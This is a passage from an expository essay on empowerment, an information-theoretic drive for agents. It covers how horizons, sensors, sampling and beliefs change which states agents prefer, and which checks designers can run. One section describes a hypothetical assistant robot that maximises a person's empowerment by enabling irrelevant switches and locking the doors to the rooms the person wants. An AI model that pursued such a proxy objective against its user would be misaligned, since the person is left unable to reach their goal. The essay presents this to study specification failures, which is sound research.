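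A moving pendulum cannot wait like this. In the simulation by Salge and colleagues, its motion carried it through regions of low empowerment to the upright position, where empowerment peaks. They cautiously suggest that the greedy rule may work better in systems with such dynamics, but in 2013 they called the conditions for its success "a completely open question". Motion alone is not enough, since their pendulum stayed at the bottom or kept swinging under some combinations of motor power and push duration.

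Later researchers often avoid the question by replacing the greedy rule. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017) trained a policy to maximise the sum of empowerment over future steps, so the agent can accept lower empowerment for a while to gain more later. The discounted sum that Ji and colleagues used in the key world has the same effect.

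Planning ahead can lead the agent to leave the small room, but only if it plans far enough. While crossing the corridor, it loses some empowerment for nine steps, and from the thirteenth step on it gains about 1 bit per step. With a planning discount factor of 0.85, the early losses outweigh the later gains and the agent stays, but with 0.95 it crosses. The empowerment map is the same in both cases, because the horizon for empowerment is still 3 steps. To predict the route, a designer therefore also needs to know the planning rule and its discount factor.

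In simple worlds, planning can apparently replace a longer empowerment horizon. Karl and colleagues trained two policies to control a ball in a box, one to maximise the sum of one-step empowerment and the other to maximise ten-step empowerment. The two policies kept the ball in very similar places.

The greedy rule also has more than one natural version when an action's outcome is random. The controller can average the empowerment of the possible next states, or it can first average how those states respond to actions and then calculate empowerment. If an action is equally likely to lead to a panel with crossed wires or to a normal one, the first method gives 1 bit and the second gives 0 bits. Salge and colleagues point out the difference and choose the first method.

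### How sampling changes the ranking

When there are too many action sequences to check, an agent can only estimate its empowerment, for example by counting the outcomes of a random sample, as the block-world agents did. Salge and colleagues derive how much such a count misses. If a random sequence leads to outcome s with probability p(s), and there are N possible outcomes, then m random sequences find on average

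N − Σ (1 − p(s))ᵐ

of them, where the sum runs over all N outcomes. The logarithm of this number approximates the average estimate of empowerment. Salge and colleagues regard the count itself as an approximation, because a single sequence cannot reveal two outcomes. For independent samples, however, the average count is exact, since averages add up even when events depend on one another. The approximation comes only from taking the logarithm.

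The formula shows that sampling favours outcomes that many sequences reach. In the two-room world, this bias can reverse the agent's preference between the workshop and the corridor. At a horizon of 10 steps, the corridor offers 11 outcomes and the workshop 8, so an exact calculation ranks the corridor higher. But only one of about 60 million sequences reaches the farthest cell of the corridor, because the agent has to step away from the wall ten times in a row, while the workshop's lamp patterns are all about equally easy to find.

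| Calculation | Workshop outcomes | Corridor outcomes | Preferred place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 8 | 11 | Corridor |
| 1,000 random sequences, on average | 8.0 | 6.8 | Workshop |
| The same, without duplicate actions | 8.0 | 8.8 | Corridor |

Duplicate actions change the estimate of empowerment but never its exact value. In the corridor, waiting and the three lamp flips all have the same effect, so a random sequence wastes two thirds of its steps. For the last row of the table, the sampler therefore leaves out duplicates. It draws evenly from stepping away, stepping back and waiting in the corridor, and from the three flips and waiting in the workshop. If it kept the duplicates, it would need about 13,000 sequences before the average count for the corridor exceeded 8.

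Salge and colleagues see some advantages in this bias. An outcome the agent can reach by several routes remains available if one route closes, so it may deserve more weight. The agent also reacts more strongly to nearby dangers, which block many sequences, than to changes at the edge of its horizon. Because the estimates vary randomly, the agent sometimes leaves a local peak where an exact greedy agent would stay.

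### Three answers to the same lava

Randomness in the estimates can also make identical agents behave differently. In another block-world experiment, Salge and colleagues placed the climbing agent in one corner of a world 8 blocks long, 3 wide and 7 high. The lowest four levels were earth, and a block of lava in another corner spread every five turns. Every run had the same starting position and settings, so only the random choices in sampling and tie-breaking could make the runs differ.

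At first, the agents moved towards the middle and then dug, placed blocks or walked about. During this phase, the estimates for their possible actions were all between about 55 and 65 reachable locations, so sampling noise could easily change their order. By the time the lava came near, the agents had shaped their surroundings in different ways, which affected what they could do next.

- Most often, the agent put down a block at the level of the lava and stood on it. Some of these islands were a single block, on which the agent did nothing further.
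- The next most common response was to dig a hole, cover it with a block and excavate tunnels underneath. The agent's empowerment was very low when it dropped into the hole, but it rose as the tunnels grew and ended up higher than on an island.
- Some agents stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. They could do this if they had already placed suitable blocks, mostly by accident.

Every agent survived, because once the lava was close, the fatal actions scored too far below the others for sampling noise to hide the difference. The settings therefore made survival predictable in this world, but how the agents survived depended on small, early chance events. To predict the structure, an observer would also need to know the agent's random numbers, or run the simulation many times and give a probability for each outcome.

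### True dynamics and the agent's beliefs

The block-world agents had an exact model of their world. Most agents outside such simulations have to learn one, and then act on what they believe they can do. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities of each action's outcomes, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities.

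The true dynamics and the agent's model of them can lead to opposite predictions. Suppose the lamps in the workshop are broken, but the agent's model still treats them as working. With a horizon of 5 steps, its subjective empowerment is 3 bits in the workshop and 2.58 bits in the corridor. It chooses the workshop, where its objective empowerment is zero, and the door locks behind it. Someone who knew the true dynamics but not the agent's model would have predicted the corridor.

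An agent can also underestimate a place's empowerment. If it doesn't know which button on a panel makes the lamp red, it may treat the colour as random and assign the panel 0 bits, although a single press would reveal the wiring. Salge and colleagues note that an empowerment-maximising agent may avoid a place because its model of the place is poor, even though exploring it would raise the agent's empowerment in the long run.

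Wilson and colleagues use active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience, to study how information changes empowerment. An active inference agent acts both to obtain the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. They put one in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, with the arms chosen at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it stays there.

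At the start, left and right offer the agent the same even chance of cheese or shock, so it has only two distinguishable options and 1 bit of one-step empowerment. In either arm it has 0 bits, because every further action gives the same observation. After visiting the cue, the agent can predict a different observation for each of its three actions, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The agent seeks the cue to reduce its uncertainty, and doing so raises its empowerment.

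The researchers set the agent's beliefs to the true probabilities, so the experiment does not test false beliefs. Those probabilities average over the two possible positions of the cheese. An observer who knows where the cheese is would count three different outcomes from the start and assign the agent 1.58 bits. The rise from 1 bit to 1.58 therefore comes entirely from what the agent has learned. The result also depends on the sensor. In a standard version of the maze, the agent observes its position, its reward and the cue separately, and its empowerment starts at its maximum. Wilson and colleagues built a smaller version to avoid this.

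### From simple worlds to harder ones

If exact calculation is impossible in a complicated world, a designer might try to learn from a simpler one. Karl and colleagues examined whether behaviour in simple simulations also appears in harder ones. Their agents learned a model of their world and a policy, using a lower bound on empowerment.

In the simplest of these tests, a single ball moved in a box whose walls absorbed any push towards them. The ball learned to move to the middle. Where it was too far from every wall to reach one within the horizon, it had no preference among positions, as on the flat parts of a grid map.

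The harder version had four balls, each with its own controller. Each controller received its ball's position, velocity and 40 laser measurements of the distance to surrounding objects, and controlled only the force on that ball. When Karl and colleagues averaged the actions at each position over all the balls, they found "essentially the same policy" as for one ball, with the same preference for the middle.

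The trained balls also stayed closer together than balls that moved at random, but were less likely to collide. Karl and colleagues explain that a ball's movements change its laser measurements more when another ball is near, whereas a collision restricts its control much as a wall does. A single ball that sensed only its position could not have shown this behaviour. The harder test changed the number of balls, the sensor and the type of control at once, so it does not show how much each change contributed.

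Karl and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged robot with 24 sensor readings to maximise empowerment. It learned to balance, as the pendulum had, because after a fall its leg movements have little effect on anything else. The usual reward for this simulation encourages fast forward movement and penalises falling. Karl and colleagues regard balance as a prerequisite for walking.

A more recent test gives a less consistent result. The simulated ant that Ji, Lin and colleagues trained in 2026 moved to the centre of its arena only when it learned its skills and its movement policy together. A prediction based on its body and arena alone would therefore have been right for only one of the two training methods.

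## Is the dependence a defect, and can the settings be justified?

Salge and colleagues wanted a measure that depends on the agent's body. Their 2014 paper on the block world lists four requirements for a good measure of intrinsic motivation, meaning a drive that needs no external reward. The measure should not refer to a task, should be computable by the agent from its own information, should apply to many combinations of sensors and actuators without external tuning, and should be sensitive to the agent's embodiment. They would expect a person who loses a leg or goes blind to keep the same basic drives but adapt them to the new situation. A measure that gave the climbing agent and the flying agent the same preferences would fail the embodiment requirement.

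The requirement to work without external tuning is harder to meet. In the block world, the researchers chose a 15-step horizon and decided to count only the agent's final location.

One argument is that evolution has already tuned these settings in living things. If an animal can do something whose effects never reach its senses, evolution can remove that ability at no loss. If the ability and the sense persist together, the combination probably helps in some situations. An animal that seeks states where its actions most affect its senses will therefore tend to seek the conditions its body evolved for. In their survey, Salge and colleagues give the example of fish that live in permanent darkness and have no need for highly developed eyes. They suggest testing the idea by evolving simulated agents for some other objective and checking whether their empowerment also rises.

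The argument is weaker for an agent that did not evolve. A robot's camera registers the pattern on the wallpaper as well as the obstacles, and no history of selection connects either with what the robot needs. The designer could imitate evolution, but would have to decide what to select for. Selecting sensors for high empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues did, finds variables that the agent can control, whether or not they matter. Selecting them for survival or performance introduces a goal. The 2014 paper notes that even in animals, a drive that used to help can become harmful when circumstances change.

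The argument works best for settings that describe the robot itself. Its motor strength and camera resolution can be measured, and changing them changes the robot's options. The horizon, which readings count, and the noise level assumed for a noiseless simulation are choices about the calculation. If changing one of these reverses a preference, it does so without any change in the robot or its world.

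### When a setting does the work of a goal

A sensor can direct an agent almost as precisely as a reward can. Suppose an agent on an open grid can move in four directions or wait, and its sensor reports only whether the agent is in one particular cell, G. With a horizon of n steps, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment in any cell at most n steps from G, because it can choose whether to end in G, and 0 bits in any cell farther away.

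We can also add up the scores for all horizons from 1 to 20, with less weight on the longer ones, as Schneider and colleagues do. Each step towards G then adds another horizon at which the agent has 1 bit, until it stands next to G. A greedy agent therefore walks to G from up to 21 steps away and then stays within one step of it. The designer's choice of sensor determined where the agent went, even though nobody wrote a reward function.

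This is still only part of a goal. The agent has no reason to be in G rather than beside it, because it values being able to choose between the two readings and doesn't prefer either one. Similarly, an agent that senses only the temperature of a house has a reason to stay near the thermostat but no reason to set it to 20 degrees.

### High empowerment and nothing to gain

A 2026 theorem by Ji and colleagues shows what can go wrong when the sensor includes variables that do not matter. They prove that if the rewards of different states vary independently and equally, empowerment guarantees a minimum average gain from picking the best skill. The guarantee is weak, because for an agent that can reliably reach any of 100 places, the minimum is about 0.23 standard deviations of a single place's reward, while the true average is about 2.5.

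The guarantee shrinks when rewards vary more in some ways than in others. It disappears if, for example, two states always have the same reward. Ji and colleagues then prove that the gain itself can be zero, however high the empowerment is.

The proof uses a world in which each skill leads to its own end state. Suppose a hall has 1,024 doors, each leading to a separate room where the agent then stays. If the sensor reading comes at a random time with a discount factor of 0.95, the agent has 9.5 bits of empowerment in this hall. A second hall has only two doors, which gives 0.95 bits, so an empowerment-maximising agent goes to the first. Suppose only water then turns out to matter. None of the first hall's 1,024 rooms has any, but one of the second hall's two rooms does, and the agent could have picked it.

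Unlike in the small-region theorem, the rooms can be miles apart. The agent's choice among them is worthless because they all give the same reward. A sensor that registered only water would give the first hall 0 bits and the second about 0.86, slightly less than before because it would read the same in the hall and the dry room. The agent would then choose the second hall. But the designer would have to know that water matters to choose that sensor.

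### An assistant that prefers useless switches

The same problem arises when an assistant maximises someone else's empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which a person wants to enter one of several rooms, and a robot does not know which. There is also a board of switches that do not affect anything the person wants. The robot can either unlock the doors, which disables the switches, or enable the switches, which locks the doors.

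The smallest case in which their proof applies has two rooms, three switches and a single step.

| Robot's choice | What the person can do | Person's empowerment | Chance of reaching the desired room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enable the switches | Flip one of three switches, or change nothing | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | 0 per cent |
| Unlock the doors | Enter either room, or stay outside | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits | 100 per cent |

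A robot that maximises the person's empowerment enables the switches and locks the doors. With only two switches, enabling the switches and unlocking the doors would give the person equal empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that enabling the switches gives more empowerment at every horizon if there are more switches than rooms, and that the difference has no upper limit. With four rooms, seven switches and three steps, enabling the switches gives 9 bits of empowerment, while unlocking the doors gives 3.70.

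These figures count the whole sequence of states, not just the last one, and this choice can change the result. With two rooms, one switch and three steps, the switch gives 3 bits and the doors 2.81 if the whole sequence counts. If only the final state counts, the switch gives 1 bit and the doors 1.58, so the robot unlocks the doors. If the sensor records only the person's location, the switches give 0 bits and the doors always give more, but a designer who chooses that sensor has already decided that the switches don't matter.

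Some failures occur with any choice of sensor. Suppose the controls for the two doors are swapped, so that asking for the left room opens the right one. The person's empowerment stays the same, because channel capacity does not depend on which action produces which result, but someone who keeps asking for the room they want will never get into it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for how much the outcome reveals about the person's goal.

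They built these examples to show that such failures are possible. They also tested a more favourable case, generating 1,000 random worlds with 50 states each, in which a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. They compared empowerment with a score that rises with the person's average chance of achieving a goal. The rank correlation was 0.58, meaning the two measures put about 79 per cent of pairs of states in the same order. Empowerment was therefore a useful guide to the person's chances of success, but an imperfect one even though these worlds contained nothing irrelevant for the person to control.

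### Empowerment as a default

Defenders of empowerment can reply that nobody meant it to replace a known goal. Klyubin and colleagues proposed it in 2008 as a guide for situations where an organism has not yet developed more specific drives, and they expected any particular task to be added on top. Salge and colleagues state in their survey that an empowerment-maximising algorithm will not seek out a desired state if that state has low empowerment. If a designer knows from the start that water matters, an ordinary reward for finding water is the better tool.

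This answers only part of the objection. The person outside the locked rooms does have a goal, and the robot needs a default because it doesn't know that goal. Someone also has to choose a sensor and a horizon for the default, and that choice can determine whether the default helps.

A measure based on goals also involves choices. The one Ruiz-Serra and colleagues discuss adds up a person's chances of achieving each goal on a list, so it needs the list and a model of how the person would pursue each goal. A different list gives different values, and they warn that a robot could exploit the choice of list. They do not consider any of the measures they study a safe objective on its own. But people can read a list of goals and object to what is missing, whereas few would notice from a sensor definition or a noise variance that a robot had a reason to lock their doors. The dependence on settings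 is therefore most harmful when a designer presents the result as free of assumptions.

### Choosing settings without a task

Researchers have proposed several ways to choose settings without naming a task. Each helps with one setting but takes others as given.

**Penalising sensors.** In the 2008 search for good sensors, Klyubin and colleagues subtracted 0.001 bits for each detector. This removes detectors that add nothing, but someone has to choose the penalty, and they call its exact value arbitrary, though small. Suppose each new detector adds one more equally useful reading. The twentieth then adds 0.074 bits, far more than the penalty, so only the search's limit of 20 detectors stops it from adding more. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, 14 detectors would be best. An animal or a robot spends energy or money on its sensors, but converting that into bits requires an exchange rate.

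A penalty also does not separate useful variables from useless ones. In the example with three switches, detecting the third switch raises the person's empowerment from 1.58 to 2 bits, so the search would keep that detector at any penalty below 0.42 bits.

**Finding the smallest sufficient context.** In their survey, Salge and colleagues define the optimal context, or knowledge of the starting state, as the one with the lowest entropy that keeps average empowerment as high as full knowledge would. This removes unnecessary detail, but it can also remove an agent's preference between states. With the panel that is dead on half of all days, an agent averages 0.5 bits whether or not it can tell working days from dead ones. The rule therefore selects the context that does not distinguish them, leaving the agent no reason to prefer a working panel.

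The stricter rule in the 2014 paper merges two states only if every action affects the sensor in the same way in both. This avoids the problem because merged states then have equal empowerment. The designer still has to choose the actions, the sensor and the horizon first. In the two-room world, for example, the rule discards the state of the lamps if the sensor detects only location, and the agent's position in the corridor if it detects only the lamps.

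**Matching the sizes of the action and sensor spaces.** Salge and colleagues warn in their survey that the map can become flat if there are far more action sequences than sensor readings, or far fewer, but they leave the right balance as an open question. A large mismatch can therefore be a warning sign, but it does not always flatten the map. The map of the 2005 maze is far from flat, even though the agent has nearly 10 million ten-step sequences and only 100 possible readings. Comparing the sizes also does not show which variables to include, since three lamps and a row of eight cells both provide eight readings.

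**Using the system's own time scale.** In 2017, Tiomkin and colleagues called the horizon the essential free parameter of empowerment and showed that a system's dynamics can sometimes determine it. In their example, from a study of linear systems with Gaussian noise, only recent actions had much effect on the final reading, so lengthening the horizon eventually added almost no empowerment.

Suppose the effect of a push halves every second, and the total power and the noise in the reading are fixed. The channel's gain reaches 75 per cent of its limit with a horizon of one second, 94 per cent with two and 98 per cent with three. Horizons longer than about three seconds therefore all give nearly the same empowerment.

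The designer still has to choose the power limit, the noise and the sensor. The method also doesn't work where effects last, as with a lamp that stays on, or where they grow, as with a push to an upright pendulum. Tiomkin and colleagues later divided the horizon into separate times for acting, waiting and observing, which added choices that a single time scale does not settle.

Averaging over horizons with a weighted sum removes the sharp cut-off of a single horizon, but the designer has to choose the weights. The random reading time that Ji and colleagues use has the same limitation, because the discount factor sets its time scale. If one state scores at least as high as another at every horizon, the weights cannot reverse their order. A designer could therefore trust only the preferences that hold at every horizon, but the agent would then have no preference between the workshop and the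 corridor.

### Checks a designer can run

A designer who cannot justify a setting can still find out how much the results depend on it. The simplest check is to recompute the empowerment map with each setting changed in turn. Klyubin and colleagues did this in 2005 for the horizon in a maze, and for the sensor and the physics of a box. Salge and colleagues later did it for the power of a pendulum's motor and the duration of its pushes. Each study varied only one or two settings.

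The table shows how many preferences reverse in the two-room world under the five changes from the original example. Two of these, the missing gripper and the longer stride, change the agent's body. The other three, the location-only sensor, the count of lit lamps and the blocks of four cells, change only what the calculation records.

| Horizon | Original preference | Reversals from changes to the body | Reversals from changes to what is recorded |
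|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Workshop | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3, plus one tie |
| 5 | Workshop | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 10 | Corridor | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 40 | Corridor | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

Reversals in the last column are more worrying because the agent's abilities have not changed. At a horizon of 5 steps, the agent's preference for the workshop depends heavily on what the designer records. At 40 steps, it still prefers the corridor under all five changes. The count depends on which changes the designer tries, so it does not prove that a preference is safe.

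For a larger map, the designer can compare every pair of states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues summarise this kind of comparison with a rank correlation, but they use it to compare different measures. None of the published experiments discussed so far uses it to compare two settings of empowerment.

Not every change in the map affects behaviour. When Klyubin and colleagues mapped the cart and pole in 2008, the highest score went to a leaning pole that was already swinging back towards the top, which scored about 0.07 bits more than an upright, motionless one. This pattern held when they varied the system's parameters but disappeared in a model without the cart. The agent could not reach these leaning states through its own actions, so under the greedy rule it still balanced the pole upright. A designer should therefore pay most attention to reversals in the ranking of states that the agent can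 choose between, and should also run the agent.

The designer can look for a flat map by comparing each score with the maximum, which is the logarithm of the number of action sequences or of sensor readings, whichever is smaller. If almost every state scores close to this limit, the settings give the agent too much power or too fine a sensor. But a map can also be flat well below the limit, as on open ground, so the designer should also count the states in which one action clearly scores higher than the others. If the scores are estimates, the difference must exceed the sampling error. Researchers have often reported flat maps, including those for the maze at 100 steps and the grid world that Schneider and colleagues used, but the experiments discussed here do not include such a count.

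If the agent is an assistant, the designer can also check whether people get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using records of past interactions to compare how often people achieve their goals with how often they would do so by chance. This would reveal the locked doors immediately, because nobody would ever reach a room. The check requires a record of what each person was trying to do. The researchers warn against using the result as a training reward, because that would corrupt the measurement. They derive the method mathematically but do not test it on records from a deployed system.

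Another check is to score different bodies in the same world, as Salge and colleagues did in the block world. This helps to distinguish an agent that has moved to a better place from one that has improved its surroundings. If one agent walks to the centre of a maze, a second agent elsewhere in the maze gains nothing, but if the first builds a staircase, a second agent with a similar body can use it too. The experiment used the same 15-step horizon and location sensor for every body, so it does not show whether each body would still favour the world it had built if those settings changed.
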